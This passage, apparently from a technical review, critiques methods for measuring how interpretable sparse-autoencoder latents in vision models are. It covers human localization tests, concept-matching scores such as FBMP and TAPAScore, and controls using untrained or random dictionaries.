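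These scores describe whole models, not individual latents. The study covers nearly 6,000 latents with about 1.5 clicks each, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues had about 30 answers per unit. Colin and colleagues deliberately tested many latents, because one answer on each of many latents gives a better estimate for a model than many answers on a few. But one or two clicks are too few to show whether people understand a particular latent. The table also gives medians, and a median could be 86% even if nobody could locate a sizable minority of the latents.

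### Does a good click require understanding?

The earlier version of the paper states that a participant who clicks at random scores 0.5 on average. This is true only for some heatmaps. For a random click, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the average score is

$$\mathbb{E}[s] = 0.25\,p_\mu + 0.75\,(1 - p_\mu) = 0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$$

| Heatmap | p_μ | Click at the 90th percentile | Average random click |
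|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly distributed values | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| A few high values, the rest low | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

The current version no longer makes the claim, but it still says the score puts different latents on a common scale. However, someone clicking at random would do worse on latents with concentrated heatmaps. This bias probably doesn't explain why models with concentrated heatmaps scored higher, since it would lower their scores.

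A more serious concern is that someone with no idea what a latent represents will probably click on the main object in the photograph rather than at random. The latents in this study mattered most to the classification of particular ImageNet images, and what matters for recognizing a turtle is often on the turtle. Participants could get a good score by clicking on the main object without understanding the latent. The instructions warned them that the visual element isn't necessarily about the main object, which may have discouraged some of them from doing this.

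The uninformative-image control would work here too. Participants could see the explanation for one latent and click on a photograph chosen for another, and their average score would measure how much people gain just by clicking on prominent things. Colin and colleagues used this kind of control to criticize the two-choice task but did not apply it to their own. The control could change the ranking, because ViT-B learned to recognize labeled objects and its most important latents may activate on the main object more often than DINOv2's.

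The selection of latents may favor supervised models in another way. The study uses ImageNet for the SAEs, the classifier and the photographs. Foundation models learn from much broader collections, and many of their latents may represent things that don't help to tell ImageNet categories apart. The study tests only latents that influence ImageNet classification, so we can't tell whether the gap would remain for latents drawn at random or chosen for another task, such as estimating depth.

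The clicking test measures a narrower kind of prediction than the one described in the first section, because participants know the latent is present and only have to find it. A person who believes a latent represents all animals, when it represents only zebras, would click correctly on every zebra. To expose the mistake, the test would need hard negatives, such as images of horses, and an option to answer that the latent doesn't fire.

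### Changing the answer key

If a heatmap shows the wrong cause of an activation, a participant who understands the latent may lose points. Colin and colleagues therefore scored the same clicks against heatmaps from HSIC, the other perturbation method mentioned earlier.

| Model | RISE (%) | HSIC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
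| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 |

They describe the broad ordering as preserved, with a rank correlation of 0.71 between the two columns. ViT-B still comes first, and SigLIP and DINOv2 still come last. But ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and both CLIP and DINOv3 overtake ViT-S. Some decline was likely for every model because participants learned about the latents from RISE heatmaps. Under both answer keys, people had more trouble with DINOv2 and SigLIP than with the other four models. The evidence that supervised models beat all foundation models is much weaker.

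The statistical tests may also make the differences between models look more certain than they are. Each participant contributed about 40 clicks, and the tests don't account for some people being better at the task. A smaller study with the same clicking task, *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), did account for variation between participants and between photographs. In that study, DINOv3's 6.9-point lead over DINOv2 was not significant. ViT-B's leads over CLIP and DINOv3 in the larger study are about the same size.

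Colin and colleagues also checked whether the ranking could be due to the SAEs themselves. They trained a second SAE for each model from a different random starting point and found that between 50% (CLIP) and 84% (DINOv2) of the latents reappeared. Restricting the analysis to these latents changed the localizability scores by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised models stayed ahead.

### Changing the judge of the descriptions

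Using CLIP to score descriptions could favour some models or some kinds of description. To check, Colin and colleagues scored all 4,470 descriptions again with six other models that compare images and text. In the appendix, they report correlations of 0.70 to 0.91 between the new scores and the originals. Among the five vision models of the same size, ViT-B came first and SigLIP last whichever model did the scoring, including SigLIP. The order of the other three is less certain, because CLIP came ahead of DINOv2 and DINOv3 in the original scores but well behind them when BLIP did the scoring. Comparing the descriptions with whole photographs instead of crops made little difference.

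So the choice of judge probably doesn't explain ViT-B's lead in plausibility. But all seven judges were trained on captioned images, so they may all give higher scores to descriptions that sound like captions. Any of them might score an exact description of an unusual texture lower than the name of the object it covers.

The differences in plausibility between models are also very small. When Colin and colleagues scored two descriptions of one latent against crops of its images, "stingray" scored 0.26 and the more specific "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.29. That gap is larger than the 0.021 between the best and worst models in the study.

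Like recall, plausibility depends only on strongly activating images, so it can't show that a description is too broad. People can also agree on a description that is wrong. If the top images for a grassland latent all contain zebras, everyone may write "zebra". The researchers could test each description by giving it to a second person who hasn't seen the images and asking them to predict which of several new photographs activate the latent.

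### What six models can show

Colin and colleagues looked for properties of the models that might explain their scores. They measured locality, or how concentrated a latent's heatmaps are, from 0 (evenly spread) to 1 (a single pixel). They also measured whether models and people agree about which images are similar. They tested coarse similarity with a dataset in which people picked the odd one out from pictures of three different things, and fine similarity with judgments about images that differ only in detail.

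| Property of the model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Coarse similarity | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Fine similarity | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |

The correlations in the first two rows are statistically significant and the others are not. The paper calls the figures Spearman correlations, which compare only the order of the models, but they seem to be Pearson correlations, which also use the sizes of the differences. With six models and no ties, a Spearman correlation can be 0.89 or 0.94 but not 0.91 or 0.99. Calculated from the values for each model in the extended abstract and the table above, the Pearson correlation between coarse similarity and localizability is indeed 0.84, while the Spearman correlation is 0.77, with a p-value of about 0.10.

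Even a correctly calculated correlation is very uncertain with six data points. The usual 95% confidence interval for a Pearson correlation of 0.84 runs from about 0.09 to 0.98. For the correlation of −0.48 between accuracy and localizability, it runs from −0.93 to 0.54. So the data don't rule out that more accurate models are much harder to understand, although Colin and colleagues describe interpretability and performance as largely orthogonal. They also tested 11 properties against three scores, which made a strong correlation more likely to appear by chance.

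Several other properties of these models correlate with the localizability scores about as strongly. For example, the share of variance that each SAE explains has a correlation of −0.76 with localizability, nearly as strong as the one for coarse similarity. When HSIC is used as the answer key for the localizability scores, their correlation with coarse similarity falls from 0.84 to 0.77 and is no longer significant.

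Locality is the better supported of the two explanations. It correlated more strongly with localizability and plausibility, and it would make sense for it to help, since a small highlighted region leaves people less to choose from. However, the measure of locality and the answer key both come from RISE heatmaps, so a peculiarity of RISE could affect both. Zimmermann and colleagues also looked for a similar pattern among individual neurons, but found no reliable relationship between how concentrated a neuron's activation was and how well people did in the two-choice task.

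These findings don't necessarily conflict, because one compares models on the clicking test and the other compares neurons on a different task. But the 2026 data would allow a better test than comparing six averages. Each model has between 545 and 1,305 latents with at least one click, so researchers could hold the training data and the SAE constant by checking whether people did better on the more concentrated latents within the same model.

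Across the six models, localizability correlates with plausibility at 0.84 and with agreement at 0.82, and Colin and colleagues suggest that one of the two tests may be enough in future. One test might be enough to rank models, but these correlations don't show that people can describe the particular latents they can locate. The paper includes examples of latents that scored well on one test and badly on the other.

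### Changing one model instead of comparing six

The smaller clicking study gives more direct evidence, because it compares a model with an altered version of itself. Colin and colleagues trained a new SAE on a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had trained further on human judgments of fine similarity, then ran the clicking test. After quality checks, they had responses from 119 participants.

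| Model | Fine similarity | ImageNet accuracy | Localizability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.8% | 84.0% | 71.2% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 83.9% | 78.1% |
| DINOv2 with extra training | 95.5% | 77.0% | 86.8% |

The extra training raised localizability by almost 16 points and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 7. The larger study, by contrast, found no significant correlation between fine similarity and localizability. Its six models all scored between 83.5% and 87.8% on fine similarity, a range so narrow that the study had little chance of detecting an effect. The extra training moved DINOv2 far outside that range.

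The improvement may have come from locality rather than similarity itself. The researchers noticed that the altered model's latents were much more localized and seemed to depend less on the rest of the scene. They also described these latents as less visually rich. Latents that are easier to predict aren't always more informative, and the altered model may have lost some of the context-dependent latents that make DINOv2 hard to interpret. The test measures only where people click, not whether they better understood what the latents represent.

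### Whose understanding the tests measure

The participants in these experiments were online workers, and they mostly looked at ordinary photographs. Such participants are a reasonable choice for latents that represent wheels or fur. For more specialized models, a low score could mean that the participants lacked the relevant knowledge, rather than that the latent is uninterpretable. A latent in a model of chest X-rays might fire on a sign of disease that a radiologist would recognize but other people would see as a grey smudge. Most people might describe a latent as "bird" when an ornithologist would name a particular wing pattern.

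If a study tested experts, it would probably need expert judges too. A general image-text model such as CLIP would probably be a poor judge of a pathologist's description of a tissue sample, so other pathologists would have to judge the description or use it to predict activations on new images. Experts may guess correctly because they know which features tend to occur together in their field, so the study would also need the uninformative-image control. Giving the same latents to experts and non-experts would then show how much of a low score comes from missing knowledge.

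## Do latents match concepts that people have annotated?

The tests so far start with a latent and look for a concept that fits it. Researchers can also start with concepts that people have already annotated in images, then check whether any latent fires on the same images or in the same places. The concepts can't be tailored to the latents, because the annotations were made before anyone looked at the latents. However, a latent can only match a concept that someone has annotated.

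### Scoring units against labeled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced this approach for ordinary units in convolutional networks. They merged several datasets into one called Broden, which has labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to object parts and whole scenes. Many of the labels outline a region of the image. For each unit, the researchers found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in Broden. The places where unit k exceeds this level in image x form a mask M_k(x), which they compared with the region L_c(x) labeled as concept c:

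$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

This score is the intersection over union (IoU) from the labeling tests, computed over a whole collection of images. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its highest IoU with any concept is above 0.04, and they name the unit after that concept.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes this cut-off as surprisingly low, and notes that only a small fraction of units reach it even in the network with the best results. A mask and a labeled region of equal area need to overlap by only about 8% to pass. IoU values are low partly because each unit's mask is fixed at 0.5% of the total image area. If a concept covers 10% of that area, the IoU can't exceed about 0.05, even if the whole mask lies inside the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs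 change the number of detectors but not the order of the networks. The count is therefore more useful for comparing networks than for estimating how many units people can understand.

They also applied random rotations to the 256 units of one layer in AlexNet, which preserves the information in the layer. The number of concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. So the score depends on which directions we examine, and an SAE that finds better directions than the neurons should raise it.

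Even a well-chosen single unit may not be enough to recognize a concept. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) learned a weighted combination of a layer's units to recognize each Broden concept. These combinations did better than the best single unit, by up to four times for some colours. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, accuracy for most kinds of concept levelled off at around 50 units, and many units contributed to several concepts.

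Researchers have since scored SAE latents in similar ways. *ConceptScope* (2025) uses latents to predict annotated attributes in six datasets, including textures, facial attributes and actions, and reports that they did better than the baselines. It also scores activation maps as masks for labeled objects. A patch latent may do badly on this kind of test because its map has holes. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues trace such holes partly to the training loss, which treats each patch separately. Shuffling the patches of an image would not change the loss, and nothing in it favours one latent that covers a whole staircase over several latents that each cover scattered pieces.

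### Why a clear latent can match badly

A latent may match the annotations poorly because they don't include its concept. Suppose people had labeled 10,000 of our 50,000 invented photographs as "animal" but had no label for zebras. A latent that fired on all 240 zebra photographs and nothing else would get an F1 of only 0.05 for "animal", even though its concept would be easy to name.

Bau and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their test with human raters shows how large it can be. For units that people could describe, they asked raters whether each unit's Broden label fitted the images that activated it most.

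| AlexNet layer | Broden label accepted | Human description accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 37% | 82% |
| Fifth convolutional layer | 71% | 91% |

The first layer responds to simple colours and textures, and Broden has suitable labels for only a minority of the layer's units. Relying on Broden alone would therefore make the first layer seem much harder to understand than it is.

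All 312 annotated attributes in the CUB bird dataset describe the bird, so the latents for branches and water, which participants named easily in the study by Chiaburu and colleagues, would have no correct match there.

Errors in the annotations also lower the score. If annotators missed half the images that show a concept, a latent that fired on exactly the right images would get an F1 of 0.67 instead of 1. Klotz and colleagues give an example in which the birds had striped breasts but an annotator had labeled one of them wrongly. In another example, the annotation was correct, but the latents matched to "orange upperparts" seem to represent orange in general. Three of the four images that most activated these latents showed birds without this label, because their orange plumage was on the underside.

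An SAE latent can also score low on a matching test even though its dictionary direction is right, because these tests use the encoder's activations, which can be inaccurate. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic vectors built from known directions. One SAE with about 3,000 latents recovered the directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, but the correlation between its activations and the true ones was only 0.83. When the researchers kept the same directions and optimized the activations separately for each input, the correlation rose to 0.98.

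### Combining latents to match a concept

Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs on the CLS tokens of CLIP and DINOv2, then matched the latents to the 312 bird attributes in CUB and the 80 object types labeled in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They compared the images that activate a latent with the images that have the attribute or object, ignoring how strongly the latent activates.

When a latent is treated as a detector for a concept, precision is the share of images activating the latent that show the concept, and recall is the share of images showing the concept that activate the latent. One-to-one matching pairs each attribute with the latent that has the highest F1 for that attribute.

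SAEs often split a concept over several latents, so Klotz and colleagues also developed Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), which builds a group of latents for each attribute:

1. Choose the latent that best matches the images with the attribute.
2. Remove the images on which it fires from the target.
3. Choose the latent that best matches what remains of the target.
4. Keep it if the group now has a higher F1 for the whole attribute, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

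Suppose a concept is present in images 1 to 6. Latent A fires on images 1, 2 and 3, and latent B fires on images 4, 5 and 7.

| Latents | Fires on | Correct | Wrong | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.67 |
| B | 4, 5, 7 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.44 |
| A or B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| A and B | None | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

FBMP first picks A, which leaves images 4, 5 and 6 uncovered, and then adds B. A latent C that fires on images 6, 8 and 9 would cover the last missing image but add two wrong ones. F1 would fall to 0.80, so FBMP stops at A and B.

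The last row of the table matters because the paper's printed formula for the final score almost certainly contains a misprint. The formula joins the latents with a logical AND, while the step-by-step algorithm and the test on edited images both use OR. FBMP is designed to pick latents that fire on different images, so implementing the formula as printed would wrongly give most groups a score near zero.

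A group joined by OR also can't require two latents to fire together. Klotz and colleagues motivate FBMP with the attribute "striped belly", which an SAE might split into one latent for stripes and one for the belly region. A group that joins these two by OR would fire on every bird with stripes anywhere and on every visible belly. OR can still combine latents for different kinds of striped belly.

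For choosing latents, they recommend a version of F1 that can favour precision:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Here P is precision, R is recall, and β = 0.5 gives precision more weight. Suppose a fourth latent, D, fires on images 1 to 10. Its F1 is 0.75, so selecting by F1 would pick D first and stop there, because D already covers the whole concept. With β = 0.5, D scores 0.65 and A scores 0.83, so the procedure would instead start with A, add B and reach an F1 of 0.83. In the experiments, too, selecting with β = 0.5 tended to give the highest final F1.

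The researchers usually allow at most three latents per attribute. When they allowed up to 20 for an SAE trained on birds, they used five or fewer for half the attributes. The final matching score is the average F1 over all attributes minus the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. They subtract the untrained score because a larger dictionary has more chances to match attributes by accident.

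### Pictures that differ in one attribute

A latent may match an annotated concept well only because it responds to something that often appears with that concept in photographs. One latent that Klotz and colleagues matched to "sports ball" had four tennis scenes as its top images, one of which had no visible ball. To tell whether the latent responded to the ball or the tennis court, they needed pairs of pictures in which only the ball differed.

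They made two such collections with Flux2, an image generator that can edit pictures. For synCUB, they gave it a bird photograph and a second photograph showing the desired attribute, such as a spotted breast, and prompted it to change only that attribute and keep the bird, pose and background the same. For synCOCO, they used Flux2 to remove all objects of one type from a scene. They did not add objects because the results could look unrealistic, like a car in a dining room.

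| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Replace one attribute with another | Remove one type of object |
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Attributes or objects edited | 43 | 79 |

A classifier trained on the original photographs checked each pair and flagged 54% of synCUB and 72% of synCOCO for manual review. Four of the researchers reviewed the flagged pairs. For synCOCO, they also reviewed every pair that had passed the classifier and rejected 36% of those, mostly because part of the object was still there. They did not review the synCUB pairs that had passed.

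The researchers then reviewed 150 flagged and 150 unflagged pairs from each collection again, without knowing which had been flagged. For synCUB, they rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs and 10.7% of the unflagged ones. If the sample came from all 3,063 generated pairs, about 490 of those would be bad edits at these rates, but the original review removed only 130. Roughly 12% of the final synCUB pairs may therefore be faulty. A good latent looks unresponsive when the edit fails to change the attribute, and a bad latent may look responsive when the edit also changes something else.

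Even a convincing edit may leave traces that a vision model detects. The classifiers did worse on edited images than on photographs, with F1 falling from 0.58 to 0.42 for birds and from 0.63 to 0.42 for scenes. A useful control would be to have Flux2 replace one striped breast with another. Any latents that switched on or off would then be responding to the editing itself.

### Counting the latents that switch

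The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) measures whether matched latents switch on when an edit adds their attribute and off when an edit removes it. Let I be the group of latents matched to an attribute, with z_i equal to 1 if latent i is on before the edit and ẑ_i equal to 1 if it is on afterwards. The group's response to one pair is

$$\delta = \max_{i \in I} \hat{z}_i - \max_{i \in I} z_i$$

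This equals 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if nothing changes. Averaging over all pairs gives Δ_add for the attributes that the edits add and Δ_rem for those they remove, and

$$\mathrm{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{add} - \Delta_{rem}$$

Suppose 100 edits turn solid breasts into striped ones. The latents for "striped" switch on in 40 pairs and off in 5, so Δ_add is 0.35. The latents for "solid" switch off in 30 and on in 10, so Δ_rem is −0.20. The TAPAScore is 0.55, out of a possible 2. In synCOCO the edits only remove things, so the highest possible score is 1.

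A latent group that switches at random would score about zero, because the changes in each direction cancel out. Klotz and colleagues also measured how often groups switch in either direction when the edit didn't involve their attribute. The rate was 12% for synCOCO and 21% for synCUB. They describe this as low, but in synCUB a typical group reacts to about one in five edits of other bird attributes. Some of these reactions may be reasonable, since a latent for stripes could belong to the groups for both breast and belly patterns.

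### What happens as the dictionary grows

The researchers trained four types of SAE with 128 to 4,096 latents. All except JumpReLU used K = 32, the average number of attributes per CUB image. The table shows how the scores changed with dictionary size for CLIP.

| SAE type | Match, birds | TAPAScore, birds | TAPAScore, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Rises to 2,048, then drops | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls in the largest dictionaries |
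| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 | Follows the match | Falls in the largest dictionaries |
| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Follows the match | Rises to 2,048, but is lower overall |
| JumpReLU | Dips at 256, then rises to 4,096 | Roughly stable | Falls only at 4,096 |

On the scenes, matches improved with dictionary size for every type of SAE until they levelled off, mostly at 512 to 1,024 latents. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes as the best compromise between matching concepts and responding to edits. But with DINOv2, responses to edits declined less as dictionaries grew, and the Matryoshka SAEs responded best to bird edits at the largest sizes. So the best size depends on the vision model and the type of SAE.

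The two scores diverge most clearly in the TopK result on birds. Klotz and colleagues take this as evidence that larger TopK dictionaries match attributes statistically without encoding them in a causally valid way. But the TAPAScore can also fall because latents fire less often. If a group of latents responds to edited images as it does to photographs, it should fire at its false-positive rate f before the attribute is added and at its recall r afterward. The expected value of Δ_add is then r − f. For example, two hypothetical latents might both be matched to "striped" in a collection where 100 of 1,000 birds have stripes.

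| Latent | Striped birds it fires on | Other birds it fires on | F1 | Expected Δ_add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 40 of 100 | 5 of 900 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Broad | 80 of 100 | 110 of 900 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

The two latents match equally well, and both respond to edits exactly as their behaviour on photographs predicts, but the narrow latent gets a much lower score. With K fixed at 32, the average latent fires on 25% of images in a dictionary of 128 and on 0.8% in a dictionary of 4,096, so some of the decline could come from lower recall. Dividing the measured response by r − f for each group would show how much of the decline is left to explain.

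The bird SAEs may also have had too little training data, since CUB provides only about 6,000 CLS tokens. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka, reconstruction of new bird images got worse as the dictionary grew, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. On COCO, reconstruction kept improving as the dictionary grew, but the TAPAScore fell for three of the four SAE types, so overfitting can't fully explain the falling scores.

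All of these dictionaries are small compared with those in other research. The largest has a sixth as many latents as the SAEs that Stevens and colleagues used to find the Brazil latent. The three smallest have fewer latents than the CLIP vectors have dimensions, since a CLIP model of this size represents each image as a vector with at least 768 dimensions. We can't tell from these results whether the TAPAScore would keep falling in a dictionary of 24,576 latents trained on a million varied photographs.

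### The gap to supervised probes

To estimate how high the scores could go, Klotz and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on CLIP's original vectors for each attribute. Unlike the SAEs, the probes learned from the annotations. The probes matched the attributes much better than any type of SAE did. The vectors therefore contain information about the attributes that no small group of latents isolates.

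This gap could appear even if the SAE has kept all the information, because a probe can give every dimension its own weight, whereas a group of latents is unweighted and counts as on whenever any member is above zero. Training a second set of probes on all the latents together would help test this. If they did as well as the original probes, the information would still be in the latents but spread over many of them. If they did worse, the SAE would have discarded some of it or made it harder for a probe to read.

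### Collages with known contents

Researchers can avoid annotation errors by building the images themselves. For *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) made 12 datasets of 2,000 collages each. Every collage showed four different objects from a fixed set, such as four kinds of gem. They ran the collages through a vision model, pooled its activations into one vector per image and trained an SAE on these vectors. The SAE had the same number of latents as the set had objects, which was between 9 and 20.

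For each object j, the score is the accuracy of the best latent i with the best threshold λ:

$$\mathrm{Accuracy}_j = \max_{\lambda,\, i} \; P\big((z_i > \lambda) = y_j\big)$$

Here y_j is 1 if the object is in the collage and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average accuracies for some of the methods.

| Method | DINOv2 | SigLIP | Supervised vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
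| TopK SAE | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The archetypal SAE, which requires every direction in its dictionary to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, clearly does best. The standard SAEs' accuracy scores overstate how well they do. If a set has 15 objects and each collage shows four, any given object is missing from 73% of the collages, so a latent that never fires would have an accuracy of 0.73. For a set of 20 objects, it would be 0.80. Accuracy had the same weakness for the label "zebra", and F1 would have shown more clearly how little the standard SAEs recovered.

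The collages have an advantage over photographs because the researchers choose which objects appear together, so they can show a ball without a tennis court. They also know every object in the image, so no labels are missing. But Klotz and colleagues point out that collages lack the visual richness of real scenes, which may limit their use for larger SAEs. The benchmark also gives the SAE the right number of latents in advance, which nobody knows for a real model. With 15 latents for 15 objects, an SAE has little room to split a concept across several latents, so the benchmark barely tests for the splitting that FBMP is meant to repair.

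Fel and colleagues also trained the same SAEs several times with different random starting points. For TopK SAEs on DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between matched directions was 0.54, compared with 0.93 for a relaxed version of the archetypal SAE. A latent that matches an annotated concept in one SAE may therefore have no close counterpart in another. It would be worth repeating the matching on a second SAE before treating the match as a fact about the vision model.

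### When several latents share a concept

If three latents together match "dog", we can't tell from their combined F1 whether any one of them is interpretable. One could fire on terriers, another on spaniels and the third on sled dogs, so that each has a clear name narrower than "dog". Or, with the same F1, each could fire on an arbitrary third of the dogs, and a person who studied one latent's images could never predict which new dogs would activate it.

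A group of latents can match a concept that none of its members represents. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for each bird species. Together, the latents for three orange-bellied species would match "orange belly" quite well, even if none of them responded to the colour. If they stayed active after the image was edited to turn the belly white, that would show they don't depend on it. Such matches are easier to find when groups can contain more latents, and Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that groups of more than ten are less interpretable.

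It would help to report precision and response to edits for each member separately. In the worked example, latent A has a precision of 1, so we can infer that the concept is present whenever it fires. But it misses half the concept's images, and the annotations don't show what distinguishes images 1 to 3 from the others. Someone would have to look at the images, propose a narrower name, and test that name on new images.

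The matching score is also an average over attributes, so it can leave out most of the latents. With three latents for each of the 312 bird attributes, it covers at most 936 different latents. In a dictionary of 4,096, that leaves out at least 3,160 (77%). For COCO's 80 objects, at least 94% are left out. A dictionary could therefore match every annotated concept perfectly even if most of its latents were uninterpretable. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some unmatched latents may represent backgrounds or low-level patterns, but testing this would require new annotations or people to inspect the latents.

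## Do the measures agree, and can they tell a trained dictionary from a random one?

We can test a measure of interpretability in two ways. The first is to compare it with other measures. If two measures both reflect how easy latents are to understand, latents that score well on one should tend to score well on the other. The second is to apply the measure to a dictionary that has learned nothing, such as an untrained SAE, which should score badly.

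Neither test is conclusive. Two measures can agree because they share a bias or disagree because they measure different things. A latent for polka dots, for example, may have an obvious name even though its images look little alike. A measure that gives an untrained SAE a low score may be detecting some effect of training other than interpretability. But if a measure fails both tests, we need a good explanation before relying on it.

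### Scoring an untrained SAE

Klotz and colleagues applied the second test to five measures, using CLIP's representations of the CUB bird photographs and the COCO scenes. They compared trained SAEs of every type and size in their study with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations. Three of the measures were MS, their concept-matching score and the TAPAScore, which tests whether matched latents respond correctly to edited images. The other two came from earlier research:

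- The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) trains a predictor to relate latents to annotated attributes.
- Centered kernel nearest neighbor alignment (CKNNA) measures whether images that are neighbours in the vision model's original space are still neighbours when we describe them by their latents.

They plot the results without printing the values, so the table gives only the direction of each change.

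| Measure | Untrained SAE, compared with trained | Random activations, compared with trained |
|---|---|---|
| MS | Little difference | Little difference |
| FMS | Little difference on birds, lower on scenes | Little difference on birds, lower on scenes |
| CKNNA | Higher | Lower |
| Concept matching | Clearly lower | Clearly lower |
| TAPAScore | Near zero | Near zero |

The CKNNA result arises because projecting vectors onto many random directions roughly preserves the distances between them, so an untrained SAE can keep neighbouring images together without representing any concept. CKNNA may measure what it was designed to measure, but a high value isn't evidence that people can understand the latents.

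Concept matching can distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones, but only with a suitable matching rule. Klotz and colleagues also tried a rule that uses the strength of each activation instead of treating latents as on or off. This rule separated trained from untrained SAEs on COCO. On CUB, the trained SAEs' advantage over the untrained one was close to zero, and they did worse when the rule matched a single latent to each attribute.

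The untrained SAE's matching score rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, on both datasets and with both vision models. The final matching score therefore subtracts the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. After this subtraction, the JumpReLU SAEs with 128 or 256 latents trained on DINOv2's representations of COCO scored close to zero.

The TAPAScore separated the conditions most clearly, but part of this test was easy because latents that switch at random score about zero by design. A harder control would keep a trained SAE and swap the matched groups between attributes, e.g. by testing the latents for striped breasts on edits that change the beak. A low result there would show that the score depends on matching latents to the correct attribute, not just on whether they respond to images.

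### How a random direction finds similar images

It may seem odd that an untrained SAE can get a similar MS to a trained one. But its input comes from CLIP, which has already learned to place similar images close together. Suppose x and y are the vectors of two images, measured from the average image, and w is a direction drawn at random. Over many such directions, the correlation between the two projections is the cosine similarity of the images:

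$$\mathrm{corr}_w(w \cdot x,\; w \cdot y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

A random direction therefore tends to treat similar images alike. Suppose all the vectors have the same length and a random latent fires when the projection is in the top 1% of its values. If the latent fires on one zebra photograph, it has about a 38% chance of firing on another whose vector has a similarity of 0.8 to the first. If the second photograph's vector is at right angles to the first, the chance is 1%.

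The vectors of real images also vary much more in some directions than in others. If v_i is the variance along the i-th main axis of variation, the effective number of dimensions is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

For roughly bell-shaped data, the images whose projection onto a random direction is t standard deviations above average have an average similarity to one another of about

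$$s \approx \frac{t^2}{d_{\text{eff}} + t^2 - 1}$$

At three standard deviations, this gives 0.01 if the variation is spread evenly over 768 dimensions, but 0.24 if the effective number of dimensions is 30. So a grid of images from a random latent can look fairly consistent, because the vision model already groups similar images together.

But this can't explain the result for random activations. If the activations have nothing to do with the images, MS should be close to the average similarity of two images in the collection. If a trained SAE has a similar MS, the images its latents fire on must be, on average, hardly more alike than random ones. That is plausible for the smaller dictionaries, where the average latent fires on up to a quarter of the images. Also, every image in CUB shows a bird, so even a random selection looks consistent.

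Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that MS wasn't designed to score a whole SAE. They averaged it over all latents, assuming that an SAE with more monosemantic latents should have a higher average. But two dictionaries can have the same average even if one has many more latents with very high scores. A fairer test would compare the full distributions of MS for trained and untrained latents that fire equally often.

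A high MS is correct for any latent whose images are alike, even a random one, so it doesn't show that the SAE has learned a concept.

### Random controls in language models, and a small one in CLIP

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained SAEs with partly random ones on several measures. In one test, a language model used a written description of a latent to decide which texts activated it. Fully trained BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.90, where chance was 0.50. SAEs whose dictionary directions had to stay close to their random starting points (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8) scored 0.88. All of the paper's numerical tests on real models used language models, so the numbers don't apply directly to vision models.

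These SAEs still learned a lot because their encoders could change, and the encoder determines what makes a latent fire. When Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed the encoder weights at random values, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. The comparison shows that we can learn little about a latent's dictionary direction from a good autointerpretability score, but not that latents with random encoders are as easy to describe as trained ones.

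An appendix adds a small comparison on vision. The researchers took published SAEs for layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 of a CLIP model and made a randomly initialized copy of each. They then chose latents that fired on fewer than 0.1% of the images and displayed photographs from the top, middle and lower parts of each latent's activation range. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 looked clearer than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. These are only visual impressions, since the researchers used no participants or automatic scores. Still, this is one of the few comparisons that include images below the top activations for both trained and random dictionaries.

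### Random controls for a different property

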